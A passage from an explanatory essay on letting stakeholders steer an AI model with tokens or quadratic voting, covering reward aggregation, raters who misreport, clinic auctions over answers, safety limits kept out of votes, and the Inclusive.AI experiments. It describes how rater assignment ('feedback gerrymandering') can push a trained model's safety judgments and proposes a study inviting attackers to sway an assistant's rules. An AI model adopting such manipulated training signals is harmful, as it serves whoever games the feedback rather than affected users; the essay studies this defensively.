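| Averages the rewards and trains harder (β = 10) | 88% |
| Averages the rewards and trains very hard (β = 50) | Almost 100% |
| Mixes the two behaviors in proportion to tokens | 60% |
| Gives each side a proportional number of ten disputed rules | 100% if the plain-language side uses one of its six rules on this, otherwise 0% |

When the developer averages the rewards, the result depends heavily on β, which stakeholders are unlikely to have heard of. It also depends on how the model behaved before training. If the model wrote only 20% of its notes in plain language then, the figure in the second row falls from 88% to 65%. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent developers instead take a majority vote among raters before training. That vote gives the plain-language side 100% of the influence on this question.

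The exact mixture can leave everyone worse off, even though it looks fairest. Suppose both sides value a third style, plain language with the technical terms in brackets, at 0.7. Its average reward is then 0.7, so strong training will nearly always produce it, and each side gets 0.7. Under the mixture, the plain-language side averages 0.6 and the technical side averages 0.4. Proportional influence makes more sense when no good compromise exists.

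*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a training method that aims for *population-proportional alignment*, meaning that a model should give each group's favorite answer roughly in proportion to the group's share of the population. In the paper's main example, standard training lets a group with barely more than half of the population decide everything.

Comparisons between pairs of answers don't always show what share of people rank an answer first, so Kim and colleagues use an upper limit on that share. An answer's limit is the share of people who prefer it to the rival it does worst against. The model then gives each answer in proportion to its limit. With the three styles of note, the limits are 0.6 for plain, 0.4 for technical and 0.4 for the compromise, so the model would use them 43%, 29% and 29% of the time. The plain-language side gets its favorite 43%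 of the time instead of 60% because the comparisons don't rule out that some people rank the compromise first.

They also prove that no method can both guarantee proportionality and always choose an answer that beats every rival by majority vote, so an organizer has to decide which matters more.

In experiments with a 3-billion-parameter language model, the results were far from proportional. Kim and colleagues divided how often the model gave each group's favorite answer by that group's share, and reported the result for the worst-served group. On made-up questions about favorite colors, this figure was 9%, compared with almost nothing under a standard method. On more realistic instructions, with another language model replacing the raters, it was 14% in one test and 50% in another, compared with 13% and 38% under the standard method.

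### How training can undo a fair vote

Suppose the nurses hold a quarter of the tokens and make a quarter of the judgments that train the assistant. The developer can still reduce their influence by choosing which answers they judge. For example, it could send them questions on which they agree with the administrators and leave the disputed ones to other people.

In *Feedback Gerrymandering*, Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2026) used recorded judgments of chatbot safety to test how much the choice of who rates which answers can change a trained model's behavior. They predicted from people's past judgments who would call which answers unsafe, then assigned raters to get as many "unsafe" judgments as possible. Every judgment was honest, everyone did the same amount of work as before, and each answer had the same number of raters with the same gender balance. In one test, the share of new answers that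 the trained model flagged as unsafe rose from 16% to 72%. In a second test, with the same data divided differently, it rose only from 0% to 5%.

The effect varies a lot, but an audit that counted only participants and tokens would miss it. Liu and colleagues found a partial defense in a separate test on ratings of road hazards. Setting some of the assignments by a rule that ignored past judgments reduced how far the model's scores could move in either direction.

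Training can also go wrong without anyone intending it. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a reward model may score one answer below another even if every rater prefers the first. The model has to fit all comparisons with one set of parameters, and fitting some of them better may mean contradicting a unanimous judgment. The original proof used a very simple kind of reward model, but later work extended it to richer ones.

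Near-copies are also a problem. If the developer's software generates 20 paraphrases of one answer but only one version of another, the reward model's scores can change even though nobody's opinion has changed. This resembles splitting one question into eight under quadratic voting, except that it can happen by accident.

One safeguard is to test the finished system instead of trusting the procedure. Bachmann and colleagues suggest running it on many questions, with and without a stakeholder's input, and counting how often the input made the result worse for that stakeholder. The hospital could do this for each of its four groups. Each test would be expensive if the input went into training, because the developer would have to train another model.

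### Raters who misreport

The discussion so far has assumed that everyone judges honestly. But as An and Du point out, raters who understand how a developer combines their judgments may have reasons to misreport them.

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) found in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that two existing methods for training on feedback from people who disagree are not strategyproof. In one of their examples, adapted to the hospital, patients care only about how plain an answer is, and doctors care only about how detailed it is. Answer A scores 0.5 on both, while answer B scores 0.75 for plainness and 0 for detail.

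| What the patients report | Total for A | Total for B | Answer chosen | Patients get | Doctors get |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | 1 | 0.75 | A | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| That they dislike detail as much as they like plainness | 0.5 | 0.75 | B | 0.75 | 0 |

The damage can be much worse than this. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, for one of the methods, a single strategic rater can make the result almost arbitrarily bad in the worst case. In their construction, the rater exaggerates about a feature that nobody really cares about. This worst case is not a forecast, but a company with a stake in the assistant's answers could well look for such a feature.

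Making the method fully strategyproof can also reduce the total benefit. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, because of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, any strategyproof method with k raters can end up with only 1/k of the best possible total benefit, which is a quarter for the hospital's four groups.

Their remedy is only approximately strategyproof. It estimates how much each rater values each feature, takes the median for every feature, and picks the model that does best under cautious assumptions about errors in the estimates. Exaggerating then gains little, because a median barely responds to extreme values. With d features and n comparisons per rater, the loss compared with the best possible model is at most roughly

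√(d/k) + k√(d/n).

The first term shrinks only if more raters take part, so with four groups the guarantee stays weak no matter how many comparisons each group makes. The second term grows with the number of raters, so if that number doubles, each rater must make four times as many comparisons to compensate. The proof also assumes that the developer can adjust every feature independently, which isn't true if plainer notes are necessarily less detailed.

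For a token scheme, the bigger drawback of medians is that they don't reflect how strongly a minority cares. If the nurses badly want text alerts and the other three groups don't care, the median value of text alerts is zero.

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, start from what a model does to people instead of from its parameters. They describe each possible model by its *impact*, a list of how much of each feature its choices deliver, averaged over the questions it will face. A person's benefit is the sum of these amounts, each multiplied by how much she values that feature. Seen this way, two kinds of rule are strategyproof:

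- The developer settles each kind of question by a separate vote, counting only which side people are on.
- The developer follows one person's wishes, drawn at random with chances fixed in advance.

A single model can reproduce the average effect of a draw, at least very closely, so nobody has to hold one. If the plain-language side had a 60% chance of winning the draw, the model would write plain notes 60% of the time.

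Wojtowicz and colleagues also show that ordinary training on pooled comparisons approaches a strategyproof rule when raters make no random errors and the training questions resemble those in use. This doesn't contradict Kleine Buening and colleagues, who studied methods that try to estimate how strongly each person feels. Pooled training only counts which of two answers people chose, so raters can't exaggerate their preferences. With three or more candidate answers, pooled training works like a Borda count, and raters again have an incentive to misreport.

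Both rules leave out how strongly people care, so the loss of total benefit has no limit in the worst case, when a small group cares enormously and the majority barely cares. Wojtowicz and colleagues found only limited losses from the random draw in four sets of real preferences, on kidney allocation, food donation, chatbot answers and trolley problems. Their proof requires the developer to fix people's chances before anyone reports a preference. Fixed token shares would meet that requirement, but tokens that people can move toward the questions they care about would not. An organizer who wants to measure how strongly people care therefore has to accept some risk of manipulation.

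### Choices while the assistant runs

Software can carry out some decisions exactly. If the groups use tokens to choose which ten medical references the assistant searches, it will search those ten. Software could also choose a style at random before each conversation, so that 60% of notes are in plain language. But a patient might then get a plain note on Monday and a technical one on Tuesday, so a setting for each patient would be better.

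The model still decides how to use what it finds. It could search all ten references and nearly always quote the same one, so the hospital would have to check many answers. Bachmann and colleagues make a similar point about the chatbot that advises students. It is unfair if the chatbot repeatedly leaves out a university that offers suitable courses, but a single omission doesn't prove this.

Companies could also pay money to shape individual answers. For example, two clinics could bid on what a model says when a patient asks about physiotherapy. Kleine Buening and colleagues cite several schemes that use payments to encourage honest reports, including one for online advertising. These schemes often extend Clarke's rule that people should pay for the loss their choices impose on others.

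| The answer names | Worth to clinic A | Worth to clinic B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only clinic A | $8 | $0 | $8 |
| Only clinic B | $0 | $5 | $5 |
| Both clinics | $6 | $4 | $10 |

The assistant names both clinics. Clinic A pays $1, because clinic B would have got $5 of value without it and now gets $4. Clinic B pays $2 for the same reason. If clinic A claimed that appearing alone was worth $20, the assistant would name only clinic A, which would pay $5. Its net gain would be $3 instead of $5, so it does better by reporting its true value.

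The auction handles exaggeration better than a token budget does, because the clinics would rather keep their money. Charging them in tokens would remove the advantage of wealth, but also much of their reason not to exaggerate. The more basic problem is that the patient doesn't appear in the table, so the auction selects the answer worth most to the clinics, even if the best physiotherapist in town didn't bid. A developer that earned money from every answer would also have a reason to expand the auction. The hospital wouldn't need this auction, because the rule that would let its assistant suggest outside providers lost the vote.

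### What to keep out of the vote

Some rules don't suit proportional influence. If 60% of the tokens supported refusing to help people make poison and 40% opposed it, a proportional mixture would help with 40% of those requests.

There are good reasons to keep rules like this out of any token vote. Most of the people at risk hold no tokens, and nobody can reverse a poisoning. The totals wouldn't show who was right about the danger, and someone who bought votes to remove a safeguard would only need to succeed once. The fixed safety ceiling in Chandra and colleagues' scheme for computing time follows the same reasoning.

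The main counterargument is that whoever defines "safety" can remove almost anything from the vote. The doctors could say that giving patients early test results is a safety matter, and they might be right, but any group about to lose the vote could make the same claim. Bachmann and colleagues argue that stakeholders should decide democratically even how much weight each group gets, perhaps through a council with expert advisers. They would also let stakeholders set the minimum standards a system must meet before release. The public might well choose stricter standards than a company eager to sell its product.

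One compromise is to let votes tighten safety limits but never loosen them. This would work for poisons, but refusing to answer can also hurt people. An assistant that wouldn't discuss overdoses couldn't help a parent whose child had swallowed pills. The administrators could also present a ban on discussing complaints as a safety measure.

It would probably be better to keep a short, public list of limits outside the vote. The list would cover only severe and irreversible harm, and someone other than the developer would approve it. Early test results would then stay in the vote.

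For less extreme harms, Wojtowicz and colleagues show how to set a floor under each person's or group's benefit. A floor gives extra weight to anyone who would otherwise fall below it. In their data on chatbot answers from 2,387 people, both standard training and the strategyproof rule left some people worse off than a model that chose at random would have. A floor can prevent this, but it lowers the average benefit, mostly because of a few people whose preferences conflict with everyone else's. It also overrides the token shares, so whoever sets the floor has power that no one can get by spending tokens.

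## Experiments with tokens on AI behavior

Only one research project appears to have given people tokens to spend on how an AI system should behave. Tanusree Sharma and her colleagues built a platform called Inclusive.AI and ran two experiments on it, with fewer than 300 people in total. *Inclusive.AI*, by Sharma, Kwon and colleagues, describes the first, on stereotypes in generated images. OpenAI funded that experiment and made DALL·E, the image generator that participants discussed. *Aligning AI with Public Values*, by Sharma, Potter and colleagues, reports the second, on AI summaries of a political debate.

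### How the platform worked

Both experiments had the same four steps:

1. Participants looked at something an AI system had produced and told a chatbot what they thought of it.
2. They discussed it with other participants.
3. They spent tokens on four options for changing the system.
4. They answered a survey about the process.

The platform recorded votes through Snapshot, the blockchain voting software, but participants got their tokens for free instead of buying them.

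The platform randomly assigned each person to one of four versions of the vote, which combined two voting rules with two ways of handing out tokens. The first rule was quadratic voting, and under the second, each token gave one vote. Sharma and colleagues often call the second rule "ranked" voting, but participants divided their tokens among the options. Snapshot's guide, *Voting types*, calls this weighted voting and lists it separately from ranked choice.

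Either everyone got the same number of tokens, or 20% of participants got 80% of the tokens, to imitate the influence of early adopters. In a group of 25, the unequal split gives five people 16 times as many tokens each as each of the other twenty. Under weighted voting, those five control 80% of the votes. Under quadratic voting, if everyone puts all their tokens on one option, each of the five has 4 times as many votes as each of the others, so the five control half the votes.

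### Stereotypes in generated images

In the first experiment, participants saw an image that DALL·E had made from the request "A nurse helping a CEO" and discussed whether the system should present it differently. The first round had 102 people from countries such as Bangladesh, India, Pakistan and Nigeria. The second had blind people in the United States. The original report gives their number as 81, for a total of 183, but *Democratic governance through DAO-based deliberation and voting for inclusive decision making* (Sharma, Potter and colleagues, 2026) reports 75, for a total of 177.

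The options were to keep the current model, use additional information about the user, track and apply the user's preferences, or add specific flags or tags to requests. The table shows the average share of tokens that participants put on each option. Some rows add up to well under 100%, perhaps because some participants left tokens unspent.

| Version of the vote | People | Keep model | User information | User preferences | Flags or tags |
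|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Round 1: Global South** | | | | | |
| Quadratic, equal tokens | 26 | 16% | 16% | 32% | 26% |
| Quadratic, unequal tokens | 24 | 9% | 15% | 34% | 26% |
| Weighted, equal tokens | 27 | 15% | 25% | 32% | 21% |
| Weighted, unequal tokens | 25 | 11% | 28% | 30% | 23% |
| **Round 2: blind US users** | | | | | |
| Quadratic, equal tokens | 20 | 12% | 21% | 28% | 33% |
| Quadratic, unequal tokens | 19 | 11% | 21% | 32% | 34% |
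| Weighted, equal tokens | 18 | 5% | 18% | 36% | 41% |
| Weighted, unequal tokens | 18 | 11% | 28% | 38% | 22% |

Among the 102 people in round 1, the voting rule had a statistically significant effect on how people divided their tokens (p = 0.022), mostly because the second option got 11 percentage points less under quadratic voting. How the organizers handed out tokens had no detectable effect (p = 0.63). In round 2, neither effect was significant (p = 0.37 for the rule and 0.40 for the distribution), and the second option got only 2 percentage points less under quadratic voting. The round 1 result may therefore be due to chance or specific to those participants.

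The largest gap in the table is in round 2, where flags or tags got 41% under weighted voting when tokens were equal and 22% when they were unequal. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the distribution of tokens significantly affected the outcome, but the test they cite has a p-value of 0.08, above the usual cutoff of 0.05. It's also hard to see why an unequal distribution of tokens would make people like flags less.

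None of the four options addressed whether the system should show a nurse as a woman when the user hasn't specified a gender. Some participants thought showing a woman was accurate because most nurses are women, while others wanted the system to represent people more broadly. The vote left the developer to resolve that disagreement. The options were also compatible, since a developer could both use people's preferences and add tags to their requests.

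### Summaries of a political debate

The second experiment used a six-minute clip from a 2020 US presidential debate, with an interpretation by GPT-4. All 114 participants lived in the United States. They could vote to keep the current model, have it give more specific facts, add a way for users to send feedback, or have it analyze the speakers' emotions.

| Version of the vote | People | Keep model | More facts | User feedback | Emotions |
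|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic, equal tokens | 29 | 8% | 43% | 15% | 26% |
| Quadratic, unequal tokens | 30 | 12% | 33% | 22% | 31% |
| Weighted, equal tokens | 27 | 12% | 39% | 19% | 29% |
| Weighted, unequal tokens | 28 | 14% | 40% | 19% | 24% |

The options ranked in the same order in all four versions, with facts first, then emotions, feedback and the current model. With the equal and unequal groups combined, quadratic and weighted voting differ by at most 3 percentage points on any option. Sharma and colleagues take the consistent support for facts and emotions as a sign of stable preferences, which seems right. But they write in their abstract that voting methods "significantly influence outcomes", and they report no test of whether the voting rule changed the shares in this experiment.

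They also note that the gap between emotions and feedback was narrower when tokens were unequal, and attribute this to the early adopters' power. The averages can't support this explanation, because they weight each person equally. Someone with 16 tokens who puts half on facts moves the average as much as someone with 1 token who does the same.

The vote suggests a difference between experts and the public. In interviews beforehand, ten journalists complained that the AI's account missed the tone and drama of the debate, whereas the public put more tokens on facts than on emotions. A developer that consulted only journalists might have chosen differently, though ten interviews are a small sample.

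### Did the rule change who won?

The original report on the image experiment says that different versions of the vote "led to different winning outcomes". Average token shares can't confirm or refute this, because the option with the largest average share doesn't necessarily win. Under quadratic voting, an option with fewer tokens can win if those tokens come from more people. With unequal tokens, the winner also depends on what the largest holders chose.

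Even if the winners differed, that would be weak evidence that the rules caused the difference, because each version of the vote had only 18 to 27 people per round and the leading options were often close. Two groups that small could easily pick different winners under the same rule. Counting one set of ballots under both rules, as the analysis of Wieliczka's budget vote did, would be more informative, although people might also fill in their ballots differently if they knew the rule had changed.

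Some evidence suggests that participants weren't trying to win. Under weighted voting, as under any flat price per vote, someone who wants to influence the result should normally put every token on one of the leading options. If everyone in round 1 of the image experiment had done this, the share of tokens each person gave the most popular option would have had a standard deviation of about 47 percentage points. When participants had equal tokens, the actual figure was 20. People seem to have used their tokens to describe their opinions, much as they would on a rating scale. That's reasonable if nothing depends on the result, but they might behave quite differently in a binding vote.

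Both papers also state that quadratic voting gave marginalized voices significantly more impact than one-person-one-vote would have, but neither experiment included a one-person-one-vote group for comparison. In the image experiment, the team recruited all the participants because they belonged to an underserved group, so there was no majority for them to outvote.

### What participants thought of the process

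Participants in the image experiment rated it 6.2 out of 7 for being enjoyable or meaningful, and 5.8 for whether they would trust it to settle questions about stereotypes. They may have been inclined to rate it highly, since about half already used AI assistants almost every day. According to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024), some funded teams found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI.

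The survey also asked about fairness and aspects of democracy, using categories from a project that measures how democratic countries are. The table shows how quadratic voting changed people's answers, on a five-point scale, in the image experiment.

| Measure | Effect of quadratic voting | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| The voting method was fair | +0.39 | 0.037 |
| Political equality | +0.26 | 0.058 |
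| Participatory democracy | −0.22 | 0.044 |
| Liberal democracy | −0.21 | 0.059 |
| Civil liberties | −0.20 | 0.022 |
| Judicial constraints on the executive | −0.21 | 0.081 |
| The process was good at maintaining order | −0.33 | 0.031 |

Sharma and colleagues emphasize the first two rows and describe the last as an improvement, although the number is negative. Overall, the results are mixed. With 23 measures, about one significant result would be expected by chance even if the rule made no difference. It is also unclear what people had in mind when they rated judicial constraints on the executive, since the vote was about an image generator.

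Equal tokens had a clearer effect. Participants were less worried that the distribution of voting power would lead to unexpected outcomes, by almost one point out of five.

In the debate experiment, the main evidence that the rules increased trust comes from answers to a similar question about unexpected outcomes. Quadratic voting raised scores on this question by 0.48 points (p = 0.013), and equal tokens raised them by 0.40 (p = 0.038). But in a further analysis, the two worked mostly in combination. By a rough calculation from the published coefficients, neither helped on its own, but together they raised the score by about 0.9 points compared with weighted voting and unequal tokens.

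Equal tokens also raised perceived political equality by 0.81 points (p < 0.001), one of the strongest results in either experiment, but this mostly shows that people notice when they have been treated equally. The survey questions are also odd. One asks whether wealthy individuals have more political influence than ordinary citizens, without mentioning the vote.

However, quadratic voting with equal tokens, the version that Sharma and colleagues favor, came last in a more general rating of satisfaction. It averaged 3.89 out of 5, compared with 4.17 for quadratic voting with unequal tokens and 3.96 and 3.93 for the two weighted versions. The differences are small and could easily be noise, but they give no reason to think that people were happiest with equal tokens. The averages also combine people who had many tokens with people who had few, so they don't show whether the two groups felt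 differently.

Some participants doubted that their votes would matter. One disabled participant in the image experiment was "skeptical that developers will do the right thing", and mentioned commercial needs and time constraints. Participants in the debate experiment had similar doubts. Sharma and colleagues suggest government guidelines and audits to check that developers comply.

### What happened next

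The skeptics' doubts had some basis at first. In its January 2024 update on the grant program, OpenAI didn't report changing DALL·E because of the vote, but it said it would form a team to build public input into its models and would run pilots with the funded teams' prototypes.

According to the same update, many of the funded teams found that public opinion changed often, sometimes from day to day. Voting in the debate experiment was open for 48 hours, and neither experiment included a repeat vote. A developer that trained a model on one such vote might be relying on opinions that people held only briefly.

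Sharma and colleagues have since proposed adding a "Challenge this Response" button to chatbots, which would let users discuss a bad answer and vote on improvements. This would make participation easier but also make manipulation more rewarding. For example, a company that disliked a chatbot's answer about its product could challenge it every day.

The team's papers mention such problems, including fake accounts and misleading statements, and the original report says that a black market in votes is hard to suppress under quadratic voting. It suggests having language models stand in for voters, because software can stop the models from trading votes. But the experiments gave participants no reason to lie or trade votes, and no second vote in which to use what they had learned.

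Later work hasn't filled the gap. On Gitcoin's *InclusiveAI* funding page, the team seeks money to test a variant called plural quadratic voting with users, but there seem to be no published results. *Generative AI voting* uses language models to imitate voters in US elections and in Aarau's budget vote, so it doesn't address people voting on AI.

### A better test

A more useful experiment would study many small groups per voting method instead of one large group, because each group produces only one result per vote. Suppose researchers recruit 60 groups of 12 people, who use an AI assistant for six weeks. Every week, each group votes on four rules for its assistant. Twenty groups use one vote per person, twenty use tokens at a flat price, and twenty use quadratic voting.

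| Question | What the researchers would do | What they would measure |
|---|---|---|
| Does the rule lead to better decisions? | Pay members according to which rules pass | Share of the possible benefit that each group achieves |
| Do people learn to misreport? | Show each group its past totals | How far members' spending departs from their true stakes, week by week |
| Do people make deals? | Allow private messages in three of the six weeks | How many deals people keep, and who loses from them |
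| Does the vote change the assistant? | Add the winning rules to its instructions for a week | Its answers to a fixed set of questions before and after |

If researchers pay members according to how the assistant behaves, they know what each member wants, which nobody knew in the Inclusive.AI experiments. One member might earn $6 if the assistant names its sources and lose $2 from her bonus if it writes in plain language. The researchers would then know how much each result was worth to her and whether she had voted honestly. They shouldn't set payments for every rule, because people may describe their own opinions less accurately than they follow a payment schedule. For two of the four rules each week, members could vote for what they want themselves. Afterwards, they could try the assistant with and without the winning rules, not knowing which was which, and pick the version they preferred.

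Half of the groups should have private messages in the first three weeks and the other half in the last three. Otherwise the researchers couldn't tell the effect of messages from the effect of practice.

The study would cost about $130,000 before bonuses if it paid each person $30 per week, the amount the debate experiment paid for one session. Comparing two rules with 20 groups each would reliably detect only a fairly large difference, of about 0.9 standard deviations between groups. It would therefore probably be better to test unequal tokens in a second study, because adding them now would split the groups further.

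Twelve strangers with a few dollars at stake won't try very hard to cheat, so the researchers should also invite an attack. For instance, they could offer outsiders $5,000 for getting a group to pass a pointless rule, such as making the assistant end every answer with a fact about herons. Attackers could campaign, bribe members or use AI agents to arrange trades, and some groups could vote by secret ballot while others vote publicly. Participants would have to consent beforehand to the possibility that someone might try to influence them. This would put them on their guard, so a real attack could well be easier than one in the experiment.
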